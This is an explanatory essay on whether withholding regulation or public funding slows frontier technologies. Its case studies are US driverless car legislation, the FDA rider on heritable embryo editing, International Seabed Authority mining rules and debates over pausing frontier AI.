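# Can withholding regulation and public funding slow a frontier technology?

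## What withholding means and what counts as slowing

Governments influence new technologies by writing safety rules, funding research and issuing permits. They may also influence them by withholding, which means declining to do one or more of these things. Opponents of a technology often ask for withholding, especially an end to public funding, because they expect it to slow the work, and supporters protest for the same reason. That expectation cannot always be right if, as critics also complain, inaction lets companies do as they please.

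Driverless cars in the United States illustrate the disagreement. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy scholars who favor light regulation, blame the cars' slow spread partly on Congress's failure to pass a national law. The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2023) told a House committee that existing regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies developing the technology. These claims are partly about different things, since Frazier and Thierer mean cars on the road and Koopman was describing engineering work. The question is hardest for technologies that private investors are willing to pay for, because those projects may carry on much as before without public money, while projects that depend on it stop.

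### Withholding and banning

When Congress passes no rule for a technology, general law still applies to it, and states may write their own rules. The result can be a patchwork of differing state and local rules with no single national rule. Congress can end a patchwork through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state or local law on the same matter. Leaving a technology to the states is therefore also a form of withholding, because Congress could preempt them and chooses not to.

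Refusing public money leaves the activity lawful. Companies, charities, states or foreign governments may fund it instead, which economists call substitution. Refusing permission matters only where the law requires permission. Some activities are allowed unless a rule forbids them, so they may go ahead when no rule covers them. Others need a permit, standard or exemption first, so a regulator who does nothing can stop a project as surely as a ban.

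A ban requires the government to act by prohibiting specific conduct and punishing it, even when people spend their own money. Much of the history that writers cite to show that societies can slow a technology involves bans and costly safety rules, so it is weaker evidence about withholding than it first seems.

Three American cases come closer:

- In 2017 Congress considered the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, which would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and preempted some state rules. Neither passed, and states and cities went on making rules of their own.
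- In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body, to cell lines that already existed. Private funders remained free to pay for work on new lines.
- In 1971 Congress stopped paying for the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land, so this case combines withheld money with an outright ban.

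### Development, deployment and location

Whether a policy slows a technology depends on whether one looks at development (what the technology can do), deployment (how widely people use it) or location (where the work is done). A city that bans driverless taxis reduces deployment within its limits, but engineers may keep improving the cars in the next state. A country that stops funding a field may lose its laboratories to another country without much changing the field's pace worldwide.

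Limiting a technology's deployment can slow its development. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) gives nuclear power as the main example. Producers usually learn from experience, so unit costs fall by a constant fraction each time the total built doubles. Nuclear plants followed that pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, builders had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Korzekwa says American safety oversight made construction ten times as expensive. French costs also began rising around 1970, but much more slowly, which suggests that American policy caused part of the American increase. Korzekwa is very unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to advance dangerous systems with little deployment.

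The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treats AI development and deployment as things policy can influence separately. It proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If developers crossed one, policy would encourage them to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as running existing models and building applications. This would slow development and speed up deployment.

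The usual worry about a slowdown confined to one country is that development will continue elsewhere. In the simulations of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower six months behind overtakes it. That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

### Counterfactuals

Measuring any of these effects requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because a technology that grows quickly under a hostile policy might have grown faster without it, and one that stalls may have done so because the engineering got harder. For past policies, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

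To estimate a future delay, forecasters have to model progress both with and without the slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this for an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. For software tasks, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the forecast, progress depends on computing power ("compute") and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. One path continues the old trend. The other follows OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which imply slower growth. On the slower path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. This four-year gap is the counterfactual delay. It assumes that AI systems do not begin to speed up AI research without extra compute.

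Hindsight also distorts judgments about restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they dropped. Historians then undercount restraint, or decide afterward that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Critics of a policy can just as easily make the opposite mistake, blaming it for a slowdown that technical problems caused.

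### Delays that developers make up, and losses that last

Suppose a technology's performance doubles every two years and a policy halts progress for four years. When work resumes, performance is a quarter of what it would have been. If progress then runs faster until it rejoins the old trend, the loss is temporary. If it resumes at the old rate, every later milestone arrives four years late. If investors and researchers left during the halt, progress may resume more slowly, and the gap would widen.

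In debates about AI, the fear of a sudden catch-up after a pause is called overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could then train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities might leap. Some people who worry about AI safety oppose pauses because a leap would leave less time to study each new generation of models.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for past technologies that followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because of better inputs. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections: a database with 135 entries, mostly recording a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technical records. Heninger also considered technologies that a government had banned and then fully legalized.

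The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines had improved in the meantime, and jet engines had become widely available to private buyers after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast gains followed, but they stopped short of the old trendline. Optical cables fit the pattern better, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. American Prohibition, which ended in 1933, left no usable cost data, and people drank less after it than before it.

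Heninger more speculatively suggests some reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the pause a year later were still stricter than what was in place before it. A ban also drives away venture capital and, more slowly, talent. A pause in a technology can also weaken demand for its inputs. AI is one of the main markets for the graphics chips it runs on, so chipmakers might improve them more slowly if AI development stopped.

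The search is good evidence that catch-up is uncommon and weaker evidence that it would not happen with AI. Heninger found few pauses of the right kind at all, so there were few chances to see a rebound. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a case where one would occur. In Gan's model capability F grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is a laboratory's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, φ(F) is the boost that current models give to research, and ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Compute doubles every six months. With ε at one half, research capacity doubles every year. A laboratory that starts a year late can then retrace the original path with an eighth of its compute where it once needed half, and Gan would put the spare compute into safety research.

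The laboratory could also go back to spending half. Gan's full-speed path takes 18 months, during which the laboratory accumulates 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, units of research effort. If it instead waits 12 months and then resumes at its old share, it reaches the same total after T months, where 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, or about 23 months. The year's pause therefore delays it by about five months.

Gan assumes that compute would keep growing through a pause, and Heninger doubts it. On this point, withholding looks more like Gan's case, because a missing federal rule or a refused grant leaves private demand for chips where it was. A slowdown from withholding should therefore be easier to make up than one from a ban. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same growth in compute weakens even a pause that both rivals respect, cutting the time the follower would need to catch up from 12 months at the start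 to under six after two years.

A temporary delay can still be worthwhile. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models people as learning about a technology partly by building it, which is risky because they cannot undo it, and partly by waiting, which delays its benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later if they learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous.

### Who raised the question for AI

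The arguments about AI mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared catastrophe from AI had barely considered slowing it. Grace counted several things as slowing: making progress slower overall, for example by reducing funding; shifting effort toward less dangerous work; and halting some kinds of work until developers could show that the work was safe.

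Grace's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning and strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace also argued that even clumsy rules slow things down, and that a delay of a couple of years would give researchers, diplomats and the public time to act. The list rests on Grace's own estimates of what would otherwise have happened, and nearly all of it concerns rules, bans or stigma, so it offers little evidence about refused funding. Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of the standard objection to refusing funding, which is that if one policymaker cuts a field's money, somebody elsewhere will pursue it. Bostrom appears to reject this argument.

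Maas, writing the same year, collected cases of delay and abandonment across several centuries. In one, which bears directly on unclear law, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In another, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the funds to more applied computing. Maas is cautious about applying these cases to AI, where companies have products and competitors. Many of the abandoned technologies had a distant, uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, and often a single institution controlled the work.

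The main weakness of the cases gathered by AI Impacts, the research group behind Heninger's study, also concerns who stands to profit. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Korzekwa, reviewing the cases on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, concedes that the gains were enormous but that it is often unclear who could have captured them.

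By 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was making part of Grace's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation but rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Both positions call for deliberate action, whereas withholding is what happens if governments take none.

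Frazier and Thierer take the opposing view in their R Street Institute essay. They argue that the status quo can be as dangerous as a new technology, and that excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard" of people whom a delayed innovation would have saved. They do not object to all regulation, but they want Congress to stop the states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models, because they expect a patchwork of state laws to deter investment and give China an advantage.

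## What is allowed when no rule exists

Frazier and Thierer think Congress's silence has held driverless cars back, while Koopman saw developers working under almost no restriction. The effect of silence depends on whether the law allows an activity by default. Most private activity in the United States is legal unless a rule forbids it, so an official who objects to something new has to point to a rule against it. New medicines need approval before they can be sold, so a medicine stays off the market if the regulator never answers.

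When no rule exists, the effect on a technology depends first on whether the law requires permission beforehand. If it does, it then matters who has the authority to grant permission and whether they can use it. An agency may lack the rules, money or legal power to approve anything. After 1973, for example, a supersonic airliner could not get permission to fly over the United States by being quiet, because regulators had written no noise standard for it to meet.

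The developer may also be able to turn to another authority, such as a neighboring state, a foreign government or a different agency with an older statute. Doing so takes time and may lose the developer some customers, but the project survives. In that case, the lack of a rule affects where the work happens more than how fast it proceeds.

Permit systems often include a safeguard against agency inaction, usually a deadline after which the agency must decide or the applicant may proceed. Embryo editing and deep-sea mining both fall under such systems, but the safeguard has not yet helped a developer in either field.

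### Driverless cars

In the early 2010s, many people assumed that driverless cars were illegal until a legislature said otherwise. In the blog post *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2013) cited a Wikipedia article that called them illegal on most public roads and a newspaper column that called them illegal in all 50 states. Smith objected that nobody had done the legal analysis, and that being new does not make an invention illegal.

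"Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States" (Smith 2014) starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, then looks for a prohibition in an international treaty, federal safety regulations and the vehicle codes of all 50 states. The treaty, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith thought that a person able to intervene would probably satisfy this requirement.

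The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets federal standards for new vehicles. Smith found that its regulations did not generally prohibit automated driving. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, so no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. In the European Union, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle first, so a missing rule can hold up a car there that could go on sale in the United States.

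State vehicle codes were the least certain part. Their drafters assumed a licensed human driver, and it is unclear how a duty to drive prudently applies to software. Smith's answer was that current law probably does not prohibit automated vehicles but may still "discourage their introduction or complicate their operation" (quoted in Legally Sociable, *A summary*, 2013).

In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith says that legality depends on interpretation and on how officials choose to enforce the law. A state that likes automated driving may conclude that its existing laws already allow it, while a state that dislikes it will probably conclude that they don't. If the legislature hasn't addressed the question, police, motor vehicle departments and courts decide it. A company can start in a friendly state without waiting for a statute, which is a large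 advantage over a company that must apply for a permit, but it can't be sure that a neighboring state will interpret its laws the same way.

In Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, Smith calls the legality of self-driving cars the "default assumption" and says that rules become more onerous once a state adopts a specific framework. A law that supporters present as legalizing driverless cars may add a new permit requirement. New York and Washington, DC, for instance, passed laws requiring companies to get approval before testing. Smith says these laws helped persuade people that legislation might not be necessary.

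### Heritable embryo editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In the United States, anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo must go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats the embryo as an experimental biological product. For most experimental treatments, a sponsor files an investigational new drug application and may begin the trial if the FDA does not object within 30 days.

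Congress changed that for embryos with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill. The bill has contained the condition since 2016 (Catholic News Agency). The 2019 version barred the FDA from spending money on applications for research in which scientists deliberately create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable change (Wagner, *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). House appropriators have included the condition again in their bill for the 2027 budget year. That version bars the FDA from using its funds to receive such an application and prevents any such application from going into effect (FDA Law Blog, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Without the second provision, an applicant might argue that the research could proceed because the FDA had not objected within 30 days.

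Congress has not made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it still requires permission and has stopped the only body that can grant it from doing so. Journalists often call the practice illegal, which is right for practical purposes, but the rider applies only to clinical trials. According to a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review carried, laboratory work on embryo editing is also highly regulated, but researchers have been making progress with it. Development can therefore continue in American laboratories even though clinical use cannot begin.

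The rider also lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill. On June 4 the full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote, on an amendment from Representative Robert Aderholt of Alabama. *What Rider?*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, treated the vote as a narrow escape. Without the amendment, the FDA would have regained only the power to consider applications for heritable editing trials, and it could have refused every one. Catholic News Agency went too far when it wrote that American scientists could have approved and run such trials themselves. Because Congress has to vote for the rider every year, it is a more deliberate way of withholding regulation than the failure to pass a law on driverless cars.

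Some companies have looked to other jurisdictions. Preventive, a San Francisco startup, has backing from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that the company was working toward the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Long said in a KQED radio discussion, *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, that Preventive was exploring other places for the research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. The reporters could not find out whether the company planned to treat American clients there. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows that the method is safe.

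A second startup, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned to begin trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's October 2026 summary of a Financial Times report, states that Bootstrap Bio closed before starting trials because it could not raise more money. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, had broken up after its founders fell out over where to run the business, and neither company had announced a scientific breakthrough. One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, started a new embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. Preventive had raised nearly $30 million in 2025.

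The rider's effect on companies' plans is easier to see than any effect on the science. A closed home market may have made it harder for Bootstrap Bio to raise money, but Preventive raised its $30 million under the same rider. The technology also faces other obstacles. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health and Science University, told Bloomberg that scientists still do not consider it safe. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said on KQED that it is feasible but that couples rarely need it. If both parents carry one copy of a faulty gene, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease. A clinic can test several embryos and implant a healthy one. If the FDA had been free to consider applications, it might have rejected them all for these reasons.

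Scientists can be punished for their work even where no specific rule covers it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison for practicing medicine illegally.

### Deep-sea mining

Almost every government treats mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as forbidden unless allowed. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), a body with more than 170 member states, controls all mineral activity there on behalf of humankind. Companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The ISA adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 and has issued exploration contracts since then, but it has no rules yet for commercial mining.

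Members have been negotiating those rules, part of the mining code, since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA's council again failed to finish them in July 2026 and will resume in March 2027. Members had not agreed on how to share the financial benefits, or whether the code covers only nodules or also deposits on underwater mountains and around hydrothermal vents. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) also reports disputes over how to price damage to ecosystems that scientists know little about, and how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

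Delay suits some of the negotiators. By the end of the July meetings, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. They have not won a vote for one, but each deadline the council misses has much of the same effect. Other members want the code finished and complain about the wait.

Under the treaty system's 1994 agreement, a member state that intends to sponsor a mining application can give the council two years to finish the rules. After that, the council has to consider an application even without them. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors one of the contractors, did so in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an October 2026 article in The Maritime Executive, notes that the ISA can accept mining applications but that no company has submitted one. A company applying now would not know what royalties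 it would owe or what environmental standards it would have to meet, and the council might still turn it down.

The lack of mining rules seems to have slowed exploration too, although exploration has had its own rules for years. The chair of the ISA's legal and technical commission told the July meeting that many contractors had spent far less than they had projected, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules. This is the most direct evidence in any of these three fields that a lack of rules can slow development as well as deployment. A company has little reason to map a deposit that it may never be allowed to mine. But the explanation comes from the contractors, who want the mining code finished and have an interest in blaming its absence.

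The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, turned to the United States for permission to mine. It holds exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority (ISA) through subsidiaries, including the one that Nauru sponsors. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and a 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. In 2025, after President Trump ordered officials in April to speed up such permits, the company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA for an exploration license and a commercial recovery permit covering many of the areas in its ISA contracts.

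The ISA's secretary-general said that mining without the ISA's approval would violate international law, and in July 2025 the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company was complying with its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In July 2026 the tribunal let it continue but told the ISA to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process. The same month, the ISA's council extended one subsidiary's exploration contract by five years, so the company is now pursuing the same stretch of seabed through two authorities.

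Other companies have followed. The Maritime Executive article estimates that companies have sought or received American rights in the main nodule region of the Pacific over an area about half as large as the area the ISA has designated there. Most of the applications arrived within a year and a half, whereas the ISA has been issuing contracts for 25 years. The Metals Company says it expects NOAA's decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13 percent on the morning of the announcement.

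The American route still requires permission, and opponents can challenge each step. In September 2026 conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of the company's exploration application. One of the plaintiffs says in Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see. Other laws have also constrained the government in its own waters, where the ISA has no authority. In November it awarded its first exploration leases there, and Tomassoni (2026) reports a private bid of $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. By the end of the month, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates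 US* (2026), a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life.

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. The lack of a mining code has coincided with this long delay, but it is restraining the industry less now that a government outside the treaty is taking applications. Some delegates at the July meetings feared overlapping claims and a race to the bottom on environmental standards. If that happened, the ISA's failure to agree on a code would have led to mining under weaker rules than the ones it was negotiating.

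### Where AI models fit

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to get a license before releasing an AI model, so AI releases fall in the same category as driverless cars. The data centers that train the models do need permits.

| Technology | Legal starting point | Effect of silence | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars (US) | Allowed unless forbidden | Companies may start, but states may read their traffic codes differently | Usually none needed; otherwise a friendlier state |
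| Heritable embryo editing (US) | Forbidden unless allowed | Laboratory work may continue; no clinical trial may begin | A country that permits it |
| Mining the international seabed | Forbidden unless allowed | Exploration slows; no company has applied to the ISA to mine | A US permit, which ISA members dispute |
| Releasing an AI model (US) | Allowed unless forbidden | Developers may release models, subject to general law | None needed |

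## Driverless cars without a federal law

American companies may run driverless cars unless a rule forbids it, so they have not had to wait for Congress. Congress has debated a national law since 2017 without passing one, and in that time the cars have gone from test programs to paid taxi services in 15 cities. People disagree about whether they would have spread sooner or further under a federal law.

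### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

The federal government normally regulates vehicles, and the states regulate their use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for new cars, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. It can also investigate defects and order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and decide who pays after a crash.

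A driverless car blurs this division because its software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. A state that asks a company to show that its software can handle a stopped school bus might be testing a driver, which is the state's job, or regulating a vehicle's performance, which is usually NHTSA's. Federal law stops a state from setting its own performance standard only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance. NHTSA has no standard for how well software must drive, so states have made their own rules. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, some states require permits, some allow only testing, and others require a person behind the wheel.

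### How the federal bills failed

In July 2017 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act. It would have overridden state and local policies that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on driverless cars. The House passed it unanimously while most members were focused on a tax bill, according to *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, a history by the Eno Center for Transportation, a research group.

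The Senate's version, the AV START Act, had bipartisan sponsors and passed its committee unanimously in the fall of 2017. The committee's text made preemption depend on manufacturers sending safety reports to NHTSA. The sponsors hoped to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition. California had much of the industry, but it also had some of the country's strictest consumer protection laws, which a broad preemption clause might have weakened.

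In March 2018 Feinstein and four other Democrats published their objections to the bill, which concerned preemption, cybersecurity and consumer protection. They also disliked its exemptions from existing safety standards, because it set no deadline for writing new ones. Trial lawyers feared that companies would use arbitration clauses to keep injured passengers out of court. Cycling and pedestrian groups wanted more protection for people outside the cars, and Democrats concerned about truck drivers' jobs wanted trucks left out of the bill.

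A new draft in December 2018 met many of these objections. It added deadlines for the standards, clarified the language on preemption and liability, and inserted the word "passenger" throughout to reassure truck drivers. Feinstein and two of the others still opposed it. Some senators considered attaching it to a year-end spending bill, but by then Congress was fighting over money for a border wall, and the Senate passed the spending bill without AV START, which expired when that Congress ended.

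Latta tried again in 2021, when enthusiasm for driverless cars had faded, and the bill never got through committee. In January 2026 Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a third version. It would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument that its driving system is safe. The manufacturer would certify the safety case itself, without waiting for NHTSA's approval, and states could not then ban the sale of its vehicles.

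On February 10 a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill, now numbered H.R. 7390. Dingell had withdrawn as a sponsor and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive 2026), but still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Opponents disliked the preemption clause and thought the bill required companies to report too little data. Supporters hoped to add it to a large transport package that Congress had to renew by the end of September, but a House committee passed the package without it in the spring. By late summer the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described a law on driverless passenger cars as unlikely in the current Congress.

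Most of the people who blocked these bills wanted some federal rules for driverless cars. Senator Ed Markey, who opposed AV START in 2018, published a report in March 2026 criticizing the lack of federal standards for the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much power the states should keep and how much companies should have to prove.

A federal law might also have settled less than its supporters expected. Sidley notes that federal safety standards must be stated in objective terms, while the 2026 bill's test is whether a car responds "appropriately" to hazards, so companies and regulators could end up arguing over what the word means. The bill's preemption clause covers making and selling vehicles, and may leave states free to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. If so, California could still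 have barred Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways, as it did in November 2026 after Waymo's cars drove into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

### The federal rule that did hold some cars back

An older federal law did slow driverless cars built without equipment for a human driver. NHTSA wrote its standards under a 1966 statute and assumed that every car would have a human driver, so the standards refer to foot-operated brakes, gear shifters, mirrors and other equipment that a driverless car does not need. A manufacturer that leaves this equipment out cannot certify that the car meets the standards, and cannot sell it without an exemption. For these cars, the law works like a permit system, because the manufacturer cannot sell them if the regulator does nothing.

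Waymo has avoided the problem by adding its sensors and computers to cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals. Those cars can meet the standards, so Waymo has not needed an exemption to carry passengers.

The main exemption for commercial use can cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Congress set that limit by statute, so NHTSA cannot raise it. The 2017 SELF DRIVE Act would have raised it in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The 2026 version would leave it at 2,500, although Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee, proposed a limit of 90,000 in a separate draft.

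Zoox, which Amazon owns, was the first company to get this exemption for a driverless taxi. Its vehicle, which it first showed to the public in December 2020, has no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 NHTSA gave the company a demonstration exemption, and it began offering free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. The commercial exemption followed on July 30, 2026, and lasts for two years. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that it covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, while the Eno Center reports 2,500 over the two years.

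The old standards probably delayed Zoox for some of the 11 months between the two exemptions, when it had a working service but could not charge for it. Their effect before August 2025 is harder to judge, because Zoox was still testing. General Motors waited longer for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel designed by Cruise, its driverless car subsidiary. It applied in 2022 and had not received one by July 2024, when it shelved the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty about the design as one reason. It also expected a version of its ordinary Bolt to be cheaper, and Cruise was still recovering from a serious crash the year before.

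NHTSA has been rewriting the standards without help from Congress. In June 2026 it dropped the requirement for foot-operated brakes in driverless vehicles. It told Reason that it planned to remove similar mandates for gear shifters, windshield wipers and defrosters, and it has also simplified applications for exemptions. As the standards change, fewer designs will need an exemption, so the limit of 2,500 will matter less. An agency can therefore do part of what the failed bills would have done, though NHTSA took most of a decade to get this far.

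### Waymo's growth since 2018

Waymo began as a Google research project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018, when AV START failed, companies were testing driverless cars on public roads, but the Eno Center found none running a commercial service with them. Waymo came closest that December, when it started charging a small group of riders near Phoenix, with staff behind the wheel in case the software failed.

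Growth was slow for several years, then very fast. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. In September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to Hubbard's calculation from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

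Frazier and Thierer complained in April 2026 that only ten cities had authorized driverless cars. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo alone reached 14 cities on September 1, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas became the fifteenth later that month. Waymo at first admitted riders gradually in some of these cities. It opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, according to its *From the road* (2026).

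Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver by the end of October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). In February the company had reported 127 million.

Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities, so a list of the cities it serves exaggerates how widely the service has spread. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area at the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, just over 50 in Houston, and a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the whole fleet was 4,000 vehicles in October and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. No company could add 16,000 cars in just over a year under an exemption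 limited to 2,500, so the plan depends on using cars that meet the existing standards.

Investors have put large sums into driverless cars without a federal law. Waymo closed a $5.6 billion funding round in October 2024 (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Five years earlier, analysts had valued it at about $30 billion (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 it took out its first loan, seeking a little over $3 billion and getting lenders to agree to $5 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). By early December it was in early talks about a sale of employees' shares that would value it at about $140 billion (中财网, 2026, *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐*).

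Most of the money, however, came from Waymo's parent, Alphabet, which was due to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Alphabet can carry losses that would bankrupt a startup. The division that contains Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Waymo's history therefore shows that a very rich owner will fund a technology despite its unsettled legal position, but it is weaker evidence of what independent investors would do.

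### Whether the failed bills cost lives

Frazier and Thierer think the growth came years late. In their Washington Examiner essay, *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they point out that more than 278,000 people died in American motor vehicle crashes from 2018 to 2024. They argue that Congress could have made driverless cars far more common as early as 2017, and that this would have saved many lives. They do not blame the bills' opponents for all of those deaths, but their argument works only if the cars were already safe enough to use widely and the bills would have put many more of them on the road.

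There is now good evidence on safety. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is the company's own figure, but it covers a lot of driving. The evidence was less clear when the bills failed, though Frazier and Thierer write as if it had been just as clear then. By late 2018 Waymo's cars had covered about 10 million miles on public roads, mostly with staff ready to take over.

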